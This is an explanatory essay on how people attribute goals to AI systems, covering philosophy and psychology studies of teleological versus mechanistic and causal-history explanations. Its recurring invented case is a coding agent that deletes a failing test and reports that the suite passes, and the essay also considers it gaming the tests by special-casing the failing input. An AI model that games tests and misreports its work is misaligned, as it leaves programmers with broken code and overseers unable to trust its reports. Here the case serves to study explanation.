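# How people attribute goals to AI systems, and whether explanations should include causal history

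## What does it mean to explain an AI system's behaviour by its goals or by its causal history?

People can explain why an AI system acted as it did by its goals ("it was trying to win the game") or by its causal history, meaning how it came to act that way. Philosophers argued over both kinds of explanation long before computers existed, and psychologists have studied when people give and accept them. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, now have to choose which kind their systems should offer.

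### One deleted test, five explanations

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, to fix a program that converts dates. The program comes with forty automatic tests, and one of them fails. The agent deletes the failing test, runs the other thirty-nine and reports that the test suite passes. The next morning the programmer finds the deletion and asks why it happened. Five colleagues give five answers:

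- By goal: it deleted the test to make the test suite pass.
- By belief: it thought the test was out of date.
- By mechanism: the failure message and the file list in its input made a delete command the most probable next output.
- By counterfactual: if the test file had been read-only, it would have repaired the program.
- By training history: during training, its developers rewarded it whenever tests passed.

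All five claims could be true at once, though different evidence bears on each. Anyone can check the counterfactual by locking the file and running the agent again. The developers' records would settle the claim about rewards. Neither check would show whether the agent "thought" anything about the age of the test.

A goal-based, or teleological, explanation accounts for a behaviour or feature by the purpose it serves. A mechanistic explanation accounts for it by the events or internal processes that produced it. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if something had been different. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review that draws on more than 250 publications, traces the contrast between purpose and mechanism back to Aristotle. For example, a pen contains ink because somebody filled it, and also because pens are for writing. The review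 also reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why", "how come?" and "what for?". Physics explains why planets are round, and their roundness has no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to roll. In the case of the deleted test, people can disagree about whether the behaviour had a purpose at all.

Miller puts even more weight on the finding that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than some alternative, which he calls the foil. If Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave it shut, but not for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too. The programmer's foil is almost certainly a repaired program. The goal answer fails against that foil because repairing the program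 would also have made the suite pass, so a goal-based explanation can be true and still not tell the questioner what they wanted to know. The belief answer does better, because an agent that thought the test was out of date would have seen nothing in the program to repair. The reward answer helps in part, since it suggests why nothing steered the agent away from deletion if the reward was the same either way, but it doesn't explain why the agent took that route.

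### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's account of how people predict complicated things is the standard reply to the objection that explaining a machine's behaviour by its goals is a mistake because machines have no goals. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways a person might predict the next move of a chess-playing computer.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from the actual state of its hardware and the laws of nature. Dennett thought that a computer's chess move could in principle be predicted this way, but that doing so would be pointless in practice. People mostly use the physical stance to explain breakdowns, such as a machine not responding because nobody has plugged it in. Someone taking the design stance ignores the hardware and relies on what each part is for, assuming that every part works as intended. A person who knows the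 chess program, for example, can work out the move by following its instructions. Someone taking the intentional stance ignores the program as well, and predicts that the computer will make the most rational move given the goals of chess, its rules and the information the computer has about the board. This also assumes that the program is well designed, and the prediction fails wherever the design is poor. People accept that risk because the other stances are impractical. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess programs had already become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance.

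The predictor need not believe that the computer has a mind. Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour a person can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he added that calling these "Intentional whatnots" instead would leave the predictions unchanged. The choice of stance is practical, and one person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. On this account, the colleague who cites the goal of a passing test suite is making a claim about how the agent's actions fit together and what it will probably do next, which leaves open whether the agent experiences anything.

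Some brain imaging evidence suggests that people can take the intentional stance towards a machine. In *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020) scanned 24 students while they played rock, paper, scissors. The students believed they faced four opponents in turn: a professional player, a person following a fixed script, a program that analysed their strategy, and a program following a fixed script. In fact, a computer chose every move at random. Believing that an opponent was playing actively, whether human or program, raised activity in a network of brain regions that researchers associate with thinking about other minds. Believing that the opponent was human rather than a computer engaged a smaller part of the same network. The sample is small, and a scan cannot show whether a student took the program to have a mind or only treated it as if it had one,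 a distinction Dennett wanted to set aside.

This stance requires so little that it fits almost anything. One can say that a thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it at 65 and thought that closing the switch would warm it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses this example in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* and argues that talk of goals is informative when it unifies behaviours that mechanisms alone would not group together. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and a physiologist looking only at mechanisms would probably find nothing that these behaviours share and other behaviours lack. Their common feature is the goal of getting food. A thermostat does one thing by one mechanism, so it has no varied behaviours for a goal to unify.

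The same idea can be used to test whether the coding agent's goal is a passing test suite. Miller describes a mark of intentional action that the psychologist Fritz Heider called equifinality, meaning that an agent blocked from one route to its goal tries another. Romeo would climb a wall that stood between him and Juliet, but iron filings drawn to a magnet would stop at it. Suppose the programmer locks the test files. If the agent then rewrites the program to return the expected answer for the failing case alone, there is some support for explaining its behaviour by the goal of a passing suite. If it stops, or repairs the program properly, that explanation loses most of its support.

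A goal explanation may survive a failed prediction, at least in part, because goals are easy to revise. Dennett noticed that when a prediction from the intentional stance fails, people first adjust what they think the system knew or how much it cared about each goal, and only later doubt its rationality. Someone who favours a goal explanation can always add that the agent had a second goal or failed to notice a shortcut. Because people attribute beliefs and desires together, using each to support the other, Dennett looked for independent grounds for attributing them. For creatures on a distant planet, he named their survival needs, the regularities in their behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection had designed them well. The last of these is an assumption about causal history. People can take the intentional stance without knowing where a system came from, but its origin is part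 of the reason to expect the stance to work. For a trained AI system, that part of the reason would have to come from its training.

### How people explain what other people do

Dennett describes a strategy that anyone can use, while the psychologist Bertram Malle has studied what people say when they explain one another's behaviour. In his account, their explanations depend on whether they see the behaviour as intentional. Malle (2005) writes in *Three Puzzles of Mindreading* that adults count an action as intentional only when the agent wants an outcome, believes the action will lead to it, intends to perform the action, and is aware of carrying out that intention while acting.

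People explain behaviour they see as unintentional by giving causes. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) illustrates how causes differ from reasons with two examples: Anne was nervous about her test results because she wanted to do well, and Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well. The same desire causes her nervousness, which she did not choose, but is her reason for studying. A reason explanation assumes that the agent was aware of the reason and that it rationally supported the act.

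People sometimes explain an intentional act by what led to the person's reasons, which Malle calls the causal history of reasons. For example, they might say that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy, or because her whole family is apolitical. Kim need not have thought "I am lazy, so I'll stay at home" for the explanation to hold, and laziness would be a poor reason to stay at home anyway. Knobe and Malle, in *Explanation of Behavior*, give the example of a mother, Jessie, who punishes her son. Her reason can be that he broke the window. Her being a tyrant cannot be her reason, but it may well explain why she saw the broken window as a reason to punish him.

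Enabling factors explain how the agent managed to do what she intended. For example, Phoebe got all her work done because she drank a lot of coffee. The coffee explains how she succeeded, but not why she wanted to finish. The example comes from *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000), a manual for researchers who sort recorded explanations into these four modes. The coder first asks whether the speaker saw the behaviour as intentional. If so, the coder asks whether the speaker explained only how the action succeeded. If not, the coder asks whether the agent had the cited fact in mind when forming the intention.

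The goal answer, "to make the test suite pass", contains no mental verb, so it can sound more cautious than "because it wanted the test suite to pass". For human behaviour, Malle and colleagues treat two such forms as the same hypothesis in different words, and the coding manual counts a bare "to do X" as a desire. Leaving out the verb is therefore not enough to avoid ascribing a desire to the agent. Because people explain unintended behaviour by causes, a listener may take the mechanism answer's mention of output probabilities to mean that the deletion was an accident. None of the five colleagues gave the kind of answer that Malle's scheme calls an enabling factor, for example that the agent could delete the test because the programmer had given it permission to change test files.

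### Three meanings of causal history

The philosopher David Lewis, whom Miller quotes, held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. By this broad definition, a mechanistic explanation gives causal history, and so does a goal-based one if a goal inside the system helped produce the act. It would then be pointless to ask whether explanations should include causal history. People who disagree about that question use "causal history" more narrowly, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

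Some people use "causal history" to mean selection history, a process that produced or kept a feature because of an effect the feature has. Thorns have such a history if plants with thorns left more offspring because animals avoided eating them. The philosopher Larry Wright, who called this "consequence etiology", held that a goal-based explanation is true only if there is such a history. The psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Susan Carey tested whether ordinary people's judgements follow a similar rule. In this sense, the question about causal history concerns what a goal-based explanation means. For example, is "the agent deleted the test to make the suite pass" true only if that effect helped to bring about the deletion? The truth of the explanation could depend on this history even if the speaker never mentions it.

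Malle distinguishes a person's reasons for acting from the causal history of those reasons, and explanations of either kind may be true of the same action. For example, Kim thought that none of the candidates was trustworthy, and Kim also comes from an apolitical family. The choice of which to mention affects how Kim comes across, since background factors, as Miller notes, can make a person look less rational and less in control than reasons do. Citing the family background as a causal history of reasons also presupposes that Kim had a reason. Malle tells people classifying explanations to use this category only where some reason lies behind the action, even if the speaker leaves it out. Anyone who denies that coding agents have reasons must therefore also deny that their actions have a causal history of reasons.

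Training history means the data, rewards and design choices that shaped an AI system's behaviour, and we can describe it without assuming reasons or selection. Miller imagines a conversation with a program that labels pictures of spiders and insects. Asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, the program answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled "spider". Miller points out that a system needs a record of its learning, as well as a model of how it classifies a picture, to answer such questions. So the practical questions are whether developers have kept such records, whether anyone can connect them to a particular act, and who should see them.

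The same fact can belong to all three kinds of history, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose the agent deleted tests during training, the suites then passed, and the reward made deletion more likely. The reward is part of the training history, and it gives deletion a selection history. If the agent has anything like a desire to pass tests, the reward also belongs to the causal history of its reason.

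Now suppose that the developers had locked the test files throughout training. The training history still includes the reward for passing tests, which may still have given the agent a desire to pass them. But no deletion ever earned a reward, so the habit of deleting tests has no selection history of its own. Or suppose that the agent picked up the habit from records of human programmers who removed tests they no longer needed. Then the habit does have a training history, but the fact that deleting a test can make a failing suite pass may have played no part in it. Someone who asks for "the causal history" of the deleted test could get a satisfactory answer in one of these cases and a misleading one in another.

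### Lay users and overseers

It also matters who is asking for the explanation. A lay user is someone who uses an AI system, or is affected by its decisions, without technical knowledge of it. An example is a shop owner whose customers get wrong delivery dates because the date program is still broken. An overseer, such as an operator, evaluator or auditor, is responsible for checking, correcting or stopping the system. One person can be both, such as a shop owner who has no technical knowledge of the agent but runs it alone and is the only one able to switch it off.

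Miller collects several motives for wanting an explanation. Heider thought that people want a stable model of a person or thing so that they can predict and control it. Malle adds that they want to make sense of what puzzles them and to manage their dealings with others. A lay user mostly needs to know whether to rely on the system next time and what to do about the harm already done, and familiar language helps with this. Thellman and de Graaf apply Malle's modes of explanation to robots in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*. They argue that people expect explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, whereas engineers also need explanations that let them trace and verify what a system did. Miller warns that the engineers who understand a system best are poorly suited to judge which explanations will be useful to lay users.

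An explanation that satisfies its audience can still be false. Miller distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it, which means showing that the decision was good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. He also observes that a convincing but less likely explanation might win a user's trust better than the true cause would. Such an explanation can harm a lay user, and it is of little use to overseers, who have to decide what to change and so need a faithful explanation, one that cites what actually produced the behaviour. If the agent deleted the test because it had permission to change test files and took the shortest route, locking the files may be enough. If its training rewarded it for passing test suites by any means, it may just find another shortcut when the files are locked, and the developers would have to change the reward.

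## Do people accept a goal-based explanation only when the goal helped cause the behaviour?

In the invented case, the agent deleted the test first and the suite passed afterwards. A colleague who explains the deletion by the pass is therefore explaining an event by something that came later, as every goal-based explanation seems to. The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim dealt with this in 1948, for human action, by treating a goal as shorthand for an intention, which does come before the act. Larry Wright's account also covers cases in which nobody intends anything. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, report it as two conditions, where X is the behaviour or feature to explain and F is its function or goal:

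- F is a consequence of X.
- X is there because it results in F.

The second condition is harder to meet. Deleting the test also freed disk space, but nobody would say the agent deleted it to free disk space unless that effect was part of why the deletion happened. A person's deliberate acts automatically meet both conditions, since someone who crosses the road to reach the other side does so because crossing gets them there. Features that natural selection has kept, such as thorns, also meet both, as do habits formed by operant conditioning, in which an animal repeats what has brought it rewards. Whether training an AI system also qualifies is a separate question.

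Another philosopher, Robert Cummins, held that functions need no history. As Lombrozo and Carey describe his view, the function of the heart is to pump blood because hearts play a causal role in pumping it, whether or not pumping is part of why we have hearts. A 1998 anthology on function in biology, whose contents are listed on the website TalkOrigins, has Wright under "Looking backwards" and Cummins under "Don't look back". If Cummins is right, an overseer could work out what deleting tests contributes to a passing suite by studying how the agent operates now, without training records. But a function in this sense doesn't readily explain why the thing that has it exists, and the programmer wanted to know why the deletion happened.

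Lombrozo and Carey ran five experiments to find out which explanations people accept, without trying to settle the dispute about which ones they ought to accept.

### Sally's caves

Earlier psychologists mostly held that whether people accept a goal-based explanation depends on the kind of thing being explained, so they would accept one for a tool or an eye but not for a mountain. But a teapot's handle has a purpose and an accidental scratch on its spout does not, even though both are part of the same object. Lombrozo and Carey therefore wrote stories that varied the kind of object separately from the history of its features.

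In Experiment 1, 36 Harvard undergraduates each read three of these stories. One set concerned Sally, who owns a canyon park where tourists picnic in the caves and like the ones large enough to echo. In the design version, Sally enlarges her caves so that they will echo more loudly. In the unwitting version, she doesn't know that tourists care about the echo, but she notices that they prefer the larger caves, so she enlarges all her caves. In the accident version, she enlarges the caves by mistake while reinforcing them for safety, and the tourists love the result. Other stories used the same three kinds of history for hats, spades, cats' ears, gophers' claws and garden rocks.

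The unwitting version distinguishes Wright's account from the idea that a purpose always needs an intention. Sally enlarged the caves because tourists preferred large ones, and tourists preferred them because they echoed. The echo therefore helped cause the enlargement, even though Sally never intended to produce echoes.

After each story, participants saw a question such as "Why are Sally's caves large?" with five possible answers. They accepted an answer if they thought that it was true of the story and addressed the question, and then rated it from 1 to 7 for how satisfying it was. Two of the answers were irrelevant, and hardly anyone accepted them. The percentages who accepted the other three, across all the kinds of object, were:

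| Answer, as worded for the caves | Design | Unwitting | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: larger caves produce audible echoes | 86% | 50% | 17% |
| Intention: that's the way Sally wanted them | 89% | 92% | 17% |
| Mechanism: Sally enlarged them | 100% | 92% | 97% |

The three acceptance rates for the goal-based answer all differed significantly from one another, but the kind of object made no significant difference. Students readily accepted the goal-based answer for caves that Sally had enlarged on purpose, and mostly rejected it for hats that glowed only because their maker had used the wrong dye.

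The mechanistic answer in the accident stories contained the word "accidentally", which reminded participants that the feature was unintended and may have lowered the figure for accidents. In every story, a person also altered the object, which arguably makes even a cave an artefact. Lombrozo and Carey concede this, but point out that participants seldom accepted purposes for accidental features of hats and tools, so being an artefact was clearly not enough to make a purpose acceptable.

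The drop from 86% to 50% is harder to reconcile with Wright's account, because the design stories and the unwitting stories both meet his conditions. Even the participants who accepted the goal-based answer found it less satisfying after an unwitting story (average rating 4.17) than after a design story (5.77).

### Why the unwitting stories divided people

Half the participants may have lost track of a complicated plot. To check, Lombrozo and Carey gave 32 students two unwitting stories each in Experiment 2. In one, Fred engineers gophers that eat weeds. His customers prefer gophers with pointy claws because the claws damage weed roots. Fred notices only that pointy claws sell, so he gives them to all his gophers. Participants judged the usual answers and also said whether Fred would probably have decided differently if pointy claws didn't damage roots.

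Across the two stories, participants agreed with such counterfactuals 81% of the time but accepted the goal-based answer only 53% of the time. Thinking about the counterfactual in the first story did not make them more likely to accept the goal in the second (56%, then 50%). Of the 32 participants, 28 gave the same verdict on the goal both times, so they weren't guessing. Only three accepted the goal-based answer while denying that the outcome depended on the function. So nearly everyone who accepted the goal-based answer thought the function had made a difference, but many people rejected that answer even though they agreed it had.

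That left two possibilities. Some people might require an intention, or people might require the process to follow a pattern they recognise, as Sally's deliberate building does and her roundabout route to the same caves does not. Natural selection can help distinguish these possibilities because it involves no intention but most students know how it works. In Experiment 3, 36 students read about the evolution of an animal's feature, such as a lemur's large eyes. Half read that anthropologists had bred lemurs for large eyes, which help them catch bugs in dim light. The other half read that this advantage had helped large-eyed lemurs live longer and leave more offspring. Acceptance of the goal-based answer was 78% for breeding and 94% for natural selection. The difference was not significant, but if intentions were essential, acceptance should have been higher for breeding. Lombrozo and Carey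 acknowledge that participants may have misunderstood natural selection as an intentional process, or may have heard biological features explained by purposes so often that the answer sounded right.

Experiment 4 avoided that problem by making an unfamiliar process look regular. Half of the 72 participants read a single unwitting story. The other half read it after two similar stories, in which Fred had also copied whatever sold best without knowing why it sold. Acceptance was 58% in the first group and 81% in the second, close to the 86% for design in the first experiment. Mentioning functions three times was not enough to produce this effect, since only three of another 18 people accepted the goal-based answer after reading three accident stories.

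The result is a little less clear than it looks, because acceptance of the mechanistic answer also rose, from 75% to 97%. Lombrozo and Carey reply that repetition made all the relevant causes look regular, including the mechanism. Reading three similar stories may also have made people more willing to accept any answer that fitted the plot.

Experiment 5 tested whether people disagree because they differ in how regular they think a process is. Another 36 students judged one unwitting story and then rated the plausibility of a similar one. For example, Carl sells bright hats without realising that joggers buy them to be seen at night, and then stocks yoga books without realising that joggers are buying those too. The 72% who accepted the goal-based answer rated the second story 6.23 out of 7 on average, and the rest rated it 5.50. This is the weakest of the five results. The difference was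 significant on the one-sided test that Lombrozo and Carey used, but would have missed the usual threshold on a two-sided test.

Lombrozo and Carey suggest that people care whether a process is regular because they use explanations to get information they can apply to new cases, a hypothesis they call Explanation for Export. People want to intervene in the world, so they need real causes, and a function that played no part in producing something is useless to them. They also want to predict, so they look for causes that are likely to make a difference again. Someone explaining a forest fire mentions the unattended campfire and leaves out the oxygen, though the fire needed both. Knowing that large caves echo helps people predict what Sally will do if she wants echoes. In the case of the unwitting Sally, it helps only those who also know that her visitors are choosy and that she follows their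 choices without understanding them. The hypothesis fits the results well, but Lombrozo and Carey devised it after seeing them, and none of the five experiments tested a new prediction from it.

### Purposes without the history

Other research suggests that people often accept purposes that had no causal role. Kelemen (1999) asked children whether a rock was pointy because bits of stuff had piled up on it or because being pointy kept animals from sitting on it. The children tended to choose the purpose, whereas adults accepted purposes only for artefacts and for parts of living things. In a second study, children first heard how such objects physically form, and only the fourth graders, aged about nine or ten, showed any shift away from purposes.

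Growing up may not be what makes people stop giving purposes to rocks and rivers. Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, studied Romanian Romani adults to find out whether the cause is age or scientific schooling. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, cite this study among the evidence that purpose-based explanations are quite common among adults without a Western education.

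Even educated adults accept more false purpose-based explanations when they have to answer quickly. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The human function compunction*, had undergraduates judge explanations such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life" at three speeds. Those under time pressure accepted significantly more of these explanations, but made no more mistakes than the others on control statements. Rottman (2017) reports the same pattern in a 2013 study of college students, humanities professors, physicists, chemists and geologists. One statement the scientists judged was that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe, according to Newswise's *Even Professional Scientists Are Compelled to See Purpose in Nature*.

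The usual interpretation is that people see purposes by default and that education teaches them to suppress this tendency, which they can't do in a hurry. Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* describes a 2007 study whose results are consistent with this. It found that patients with Alzheimer's disease were more prone to believe, for example, that water is there so that animals and plants can drink.

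### Judging by fit

Liquin and Lombrozo offer another reason why people accept false purposes. People seldom know a feature's history, so they judge by how well its form suits the supposed function. Good fit is often a reliable sign that the function helped cause the feature, because a structure rarely matches a function closely by chance. But fit can mislead people in cases like the nose, which holds up glasses very well because people shaped glasses to fit it.

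In the last of Liquin and Lombrozo's five studies, 171 adults judged 100 one-sentence explanations as true or false, with either about four seconds for each or no time limit. Thirty of the sentences gave purposes that scientists would reject, and participants accepted 52% of these on average. Afterwards, participants rated how well each feature fitted its supposed function on a 7-point scale. The reported coefficients imply that each extra point of fit multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6 under time pressure and about 2.1 without it.

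Fit mattered more to people with no time limit. This complicates the idea that people correct their first impressions once they have time to think, because if fit were only a first impression, it should have mattered less to them. Time pressure increased acceptance of false purposes, but it increased errors on the control statements about as much, from 10% to 20%, so hurrying seems to have made people in this sample less accurate in general. Liquin and Lombrozo caution that hasty answers contain more noise, which could hide an effect of fit, and that their paid online participants may have rushed even without a limit.

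Participants rated fit after judging the explanations, so the judgements could have shaped the ratings. Liquin and Lombrozo think this unlikely, partly because time pressure changed the judgements but not the ratings. People also gave high ratings of fit when the supposed goal was plainly an effect and not a cause. For example, they rated particle collisions as well suited to producing chemical reactions (5.97 out of 7).

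The earlier studies in the series suggest that hearing a function also makes people care less about mechanism. In one, 178 adults compared two explanations for imaginary animals' traits, one of which described natural selection in more detail. They generally preferred the more detailed explanation, but much less strongly when both explanations named a function. A follow-up used genes and proteins instead of natural selection. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average preference for more detail was 0.92 without a function and 0.02 with one. If the same holds for AI systems, an overseer who hears a plausible goal may be less inclined to ask how the behaviour came about.

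### Do the findings conflict?

For adults, the two bodies of evidence mostly measure different things. Lombrozo and Carey told people exactly how a feature arose and let them think about it, so their results show how people use a history they are given. Kelemen and Rosset gave people only a statement about nature and, in two of three conditions, very little time to judge it. Their results show what people accept when they have to assume a history or do without one.

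Some people who accept a false purpose may also be assuming a history that would make it true. In the study of 100 sentences, Liquin and Lombrozo found that adults accepted more unwarranted purposes if they agreed that nature is a powerful being, or that God designed the traits of living things. Someone who believes that God made the sun hot to nurture life is reasoning as Wright's conditions require, but from a premise scientists don't share.

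Younger children's answers are harder to explain this way. After hearing how objects such as rocks form, they still preferred explanations that gave a purpose. Lombrozo and Carey mention evidence that children at first understand function without regard to history, and begin to consider an artefact's history at around age five. But many of the children in the study of pointy rocks were schoolchildren older than that. Either history still mattered less to them than it does to adults, or they thought the physical process itself had a purpose.

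For adults, the answer is therefore a qualified yes. When they know the history and have time to consider it, few accept a goal that played no causal part, and many also want the process to be regular. They often accept a goal that fits well if they don't know the history.

### How goals change what counts as a cause

Thinking about goals also changes which events people call causes. *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) compared two ways of thinking about causation. On a dependence view, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. On a transference view, something physical, such as a force, has to pass from cause to effect.

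The two views usually lead to the same conclusion, so Lombrozo used stories in which they lead to different ones. In one, Alice throws a juggling ball that is heading for the "on" button of a stereo. Bob starts to pull out the power cord, which would stop the ball from turning on the music. Carol steps on the cord, so the stereo stays plugged in and the music starts. The music depended on Carol as much as on Alice, but only Alice's ball touched the stereo.

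Sixty-four people read this story or a similar one about an order for office pens, and rated each character as a cause on a 6-point scale. When Alice and Carol both acted deliberately because they wanted music, the ratings for the two did not differ reliably. When both acted by accident, people rated Alice significantly higher than Carol. The characters' goal seems to have made people care less about whether a cause was physically connected to its effect.

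Wanting the outcome was not enough to produce this change. In another experiment with 239 people, some read a version in which Alice and Carol want the music on and plan to act, but the thought makes them so nervous that they slip and turn it on by luck. Alice's lead over Carol was 0.35 points when they acted as planned and 0.87 when they slipped. However, nearly all of this increase came from the story about pens rather than the one about juggling.

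A final experiment, with 192 people, used stories without human agents, so blame alone is unlikely to explain the finding. Participants read about chemicals in food eaten by shrimps or in furniture coatings. One chemical produced an effect, another would have blocked it, and a third stopped the blocker. Participants rated the third chemical as more of a cause if they had read that its function was to produce the effect, but still rated it well below the chemical that produced the effect directly.

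Suppose a backup tool would have restored the test that the coding agent deleted, but a second program had switched the tool off. Lombrozo's results suggest that people would be more willing to call the second program a cause if switching off the tool served the goal of getting the test suite to pass than if it was an unrelated glitch, even though the test's loss depended on it equally in both cases.

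### From caves to coding agents

The stories in these experiments are about people, animals, plants, tools and other objects, not AI systems. A cave has no goals of its own, so when participants accept that Sally's caves are large because large caves echo, only Sally could have intended the echoes. With a coding agent, the intention could be the developers' or the agent's. Someone might reject "to make the test suite pass" as the reason an agent deleted tests because the developers never wanted tests deleted, or accept it because the agent itself seemed to be trying to make the suite pass. The cave studies cannot show whose intention people would consider, or whether they would care about training at all once they saw the agent as acting for reasons.

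Lombrozo and Carey also told participants the history, in a few sentences they had no reason to doubt. Lay users of a coding agent usually know nothing about its training, so they may well judge a goal-based explanation by how closely the behaviour fits the goal. Deleting the only failing test is an almost perfect fit for the goal of getting the test suite to pass. If lay users do learn about the training, it may seem strange to them, like Fred's way of choosing gophers. They could then reject a goal-based explanation that meets both of Wright's conditions, while an engineer who has often seen the same thing happen accepts it.

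A direct test would give everyone the same explanation, "it deleted the test to make the suite pass", and vary only the history. One group would read that the agent had come to delete tests more often because it was rewarded for passing suites, and another that it had copied the habit from programmers clearing out tests they no longer needed. A third group would read that a software fault had sent a delete command to the wrong file, and a fourth would read no history. Asking people which of several explanations of a self-driving car they like best would not answer the question, because the explanation changes too. If people treat AI systems as they treat caves and gophers, they should accept the explanation most readily after reading about rewards and least readily after reading about the fault. If the group with no history accepted it as readily as the group that read about rewards, that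 would suggest that people don't need to hear about an AI system's training before they accept a goal-based explanation.

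## Do people explain AI systems by goals as they explain other people, and do they mean it literally?

Most of the experiments concern robots, which participants usually see only in photographs. Researchers ask people why a robot did something and, in some experiments, compare the answers with what people say about a human. People explain robots and humans in much the same way when they have the same explanations to choose from. They cite a robot's goals less readily when they can point to its machinery instead. The number of goal explanations also depends on which answers the researcher counts as being about goals. A person who says that a robot wanted something could also mean several different things.

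### Ellis burns the cake

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (2017), Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke showed 90 university students eight pictures of a character, Ellis, in a kitchen. Ellis was a woman for 47 students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. In the pictures, Ellis mopped the floor, lied about having cooked the dinner, made a fantastic cake, burnt a cake, got a tip from the guests, broke a glass, was happy to be in the kitchen, or was frustrated over cooking. The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was on a seven-point scale. They then rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were: a conscious goal, an action, an outcome, an uncontrollable event, a temporary state, a disposition, and an attribute of someone or something nearby.

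On average, the students rated the robot's behaviour about as intentional as the woman's (4.16 and 4.14), with no significant difference. Their ratings of the explanations were also similar. Thellman and colleagues report no significant difference in 46 of 58 comparisons. Seven explanations of eight behaviours make only 56 comparisons, but the share is about four-fifths either way.

With groups this small, ratings of the robot and the woman have to differ by roughly 0.4 standard deviations to reach significance. The study could easily have missed smaller differences, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the ratings are the same.

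Four of the twelve significant differences concerned goals. Students thought a conscious goal was a more plausible cause of the fantastic cake when the woman made it (6.4) than when the robot did (5.8). For the burnt cake, they thought a conscious goal was more plausible for the robot (2.3) than for the woman (1.4), and the broken glass and the frustration followed the same pattern. Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see robots as more inclined than humans to do undesirable things on purpose. But in all four cases the robot's rating is nearer the middle of the scale, which could also mean that students were less sure what the robot intended. Even for the robot, the average rating of 2.3 means that students thought it implausible that the cake was burnt deliberately.

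The students' agreement with one another points the same way. Thellman and colleagues measured it with a statistic for how stable the whole group's average is, and an average over 43 people can be stable even if any two of them often disagree. On whether the robot controlled its behaviour, the published figure is 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the equivalent for a single student is only about 0.15. For the woman, the single-student figure is about 0.4. The paper describes agreement about the robot as excellent on nearly every question and takes this as a sign that people were confident, but nobody asked the students how confident they were.

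Students also thought that the robot had much less control than the woman over lying about the dinner, yet they found a goal nearly as plausible an explanation of its lie (5.4 for the robot, 5.8 for the woman). Perhaps they thought that somebody had programmed it to lie. They could not indicate this on the questionnaire, because none of the seven causes mentioned a program, a designer or a fault. The description "Ellis lies" also already implies that the robot knows the truth and means to hide it. People will evidently apply a scheme for explaining humans to a robot if someone gives them one, but finding out whether they would choose it over a mechanical explanation needs an experiment that offers both.

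### When a mechanical answer is on offer

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) asked 106 Italian participants to compare mechanical and mental explanations of a robot's behaviour. Participants saw 34 stories, each told in three photographs, about a humanoid robot called iCub grasping things, pointing or looking around. Below each story, one sentence gave a mechanical cause, such as a malfunction or a calibration, and another gave a mental one, such as curiosity or a desire. Participants moved a slider towards the sentence they found more plausible, and the researchers converted its position to a score from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental).

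The average score was 40.73, below the midpoint of 50, so participants leaned towards mechanical explanations. The averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78, and nine of the 34 were above the midpoint. Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take Dennett's intentional stance towards a robot, and note that the overall average is significantly above zero. That test is very easy to pass, because the average would be zero only if every participant pushed every slider all the way to the mechanical end, and someone who left every slider alone would score 50. The spread of the answers is better evidence. Among the 89 participants who had no experience with robots, individual scores clustered towards the two ends of the scale, so these participants mostly favoured one kind of explanation over the other.

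People may have favoured mental explanations more when a story showed a human with the robot. The 13 stories that do so have an average score of about 50, compared with about 35 for the other 21. Eight of the nine stories above the midpoint have exactly one person in them. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between the two kinds of story, but their analysis looked for stories on which people's answers rose and fell together, which doesn't rule out a difference in averages. The pattern would need a proper experiment, because the stories weren't designed to test it and the two with two people in them scored low (33 and 24).

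The slider also puts mechanical and mental causes at opposite ends, even though both can be true. In the invented case, all five explanations of the deleted test could be true together. Similarly, a participant might think both that a motor routine turned iCub's head and that iCub was looking for the ball. That participant could only put the slider in the middle, where someone who believed neither explanation would also leave it.

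The average of 40.73 also has no obvious point of comparison. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human in place of the robot, but participants found it very strange to read mechanical descriptions of a person and came to see the person as robotic. Participants could also have produced a different score for the robot if the mechanical sentences had been blunter or vaguer. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated draft sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mental sentences averaged 8.2 and the mechanical ones 4.3, close to the middle of the scale, and the researchers then revised 15 of the 35 pairs.

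In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) describe a 2014 experiment by Fiala and colleagues in which people could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it "identified" the location. People preferred the option that did not attribute a mental state. People will therefore tend to attribute mental states more often when they answer a yes-or-no question about whether a system "knows" or "wants" something than when they can also choose a plainer verb. Those who say yes to "wants" may only mean that the word describes what the system does better than no description would.

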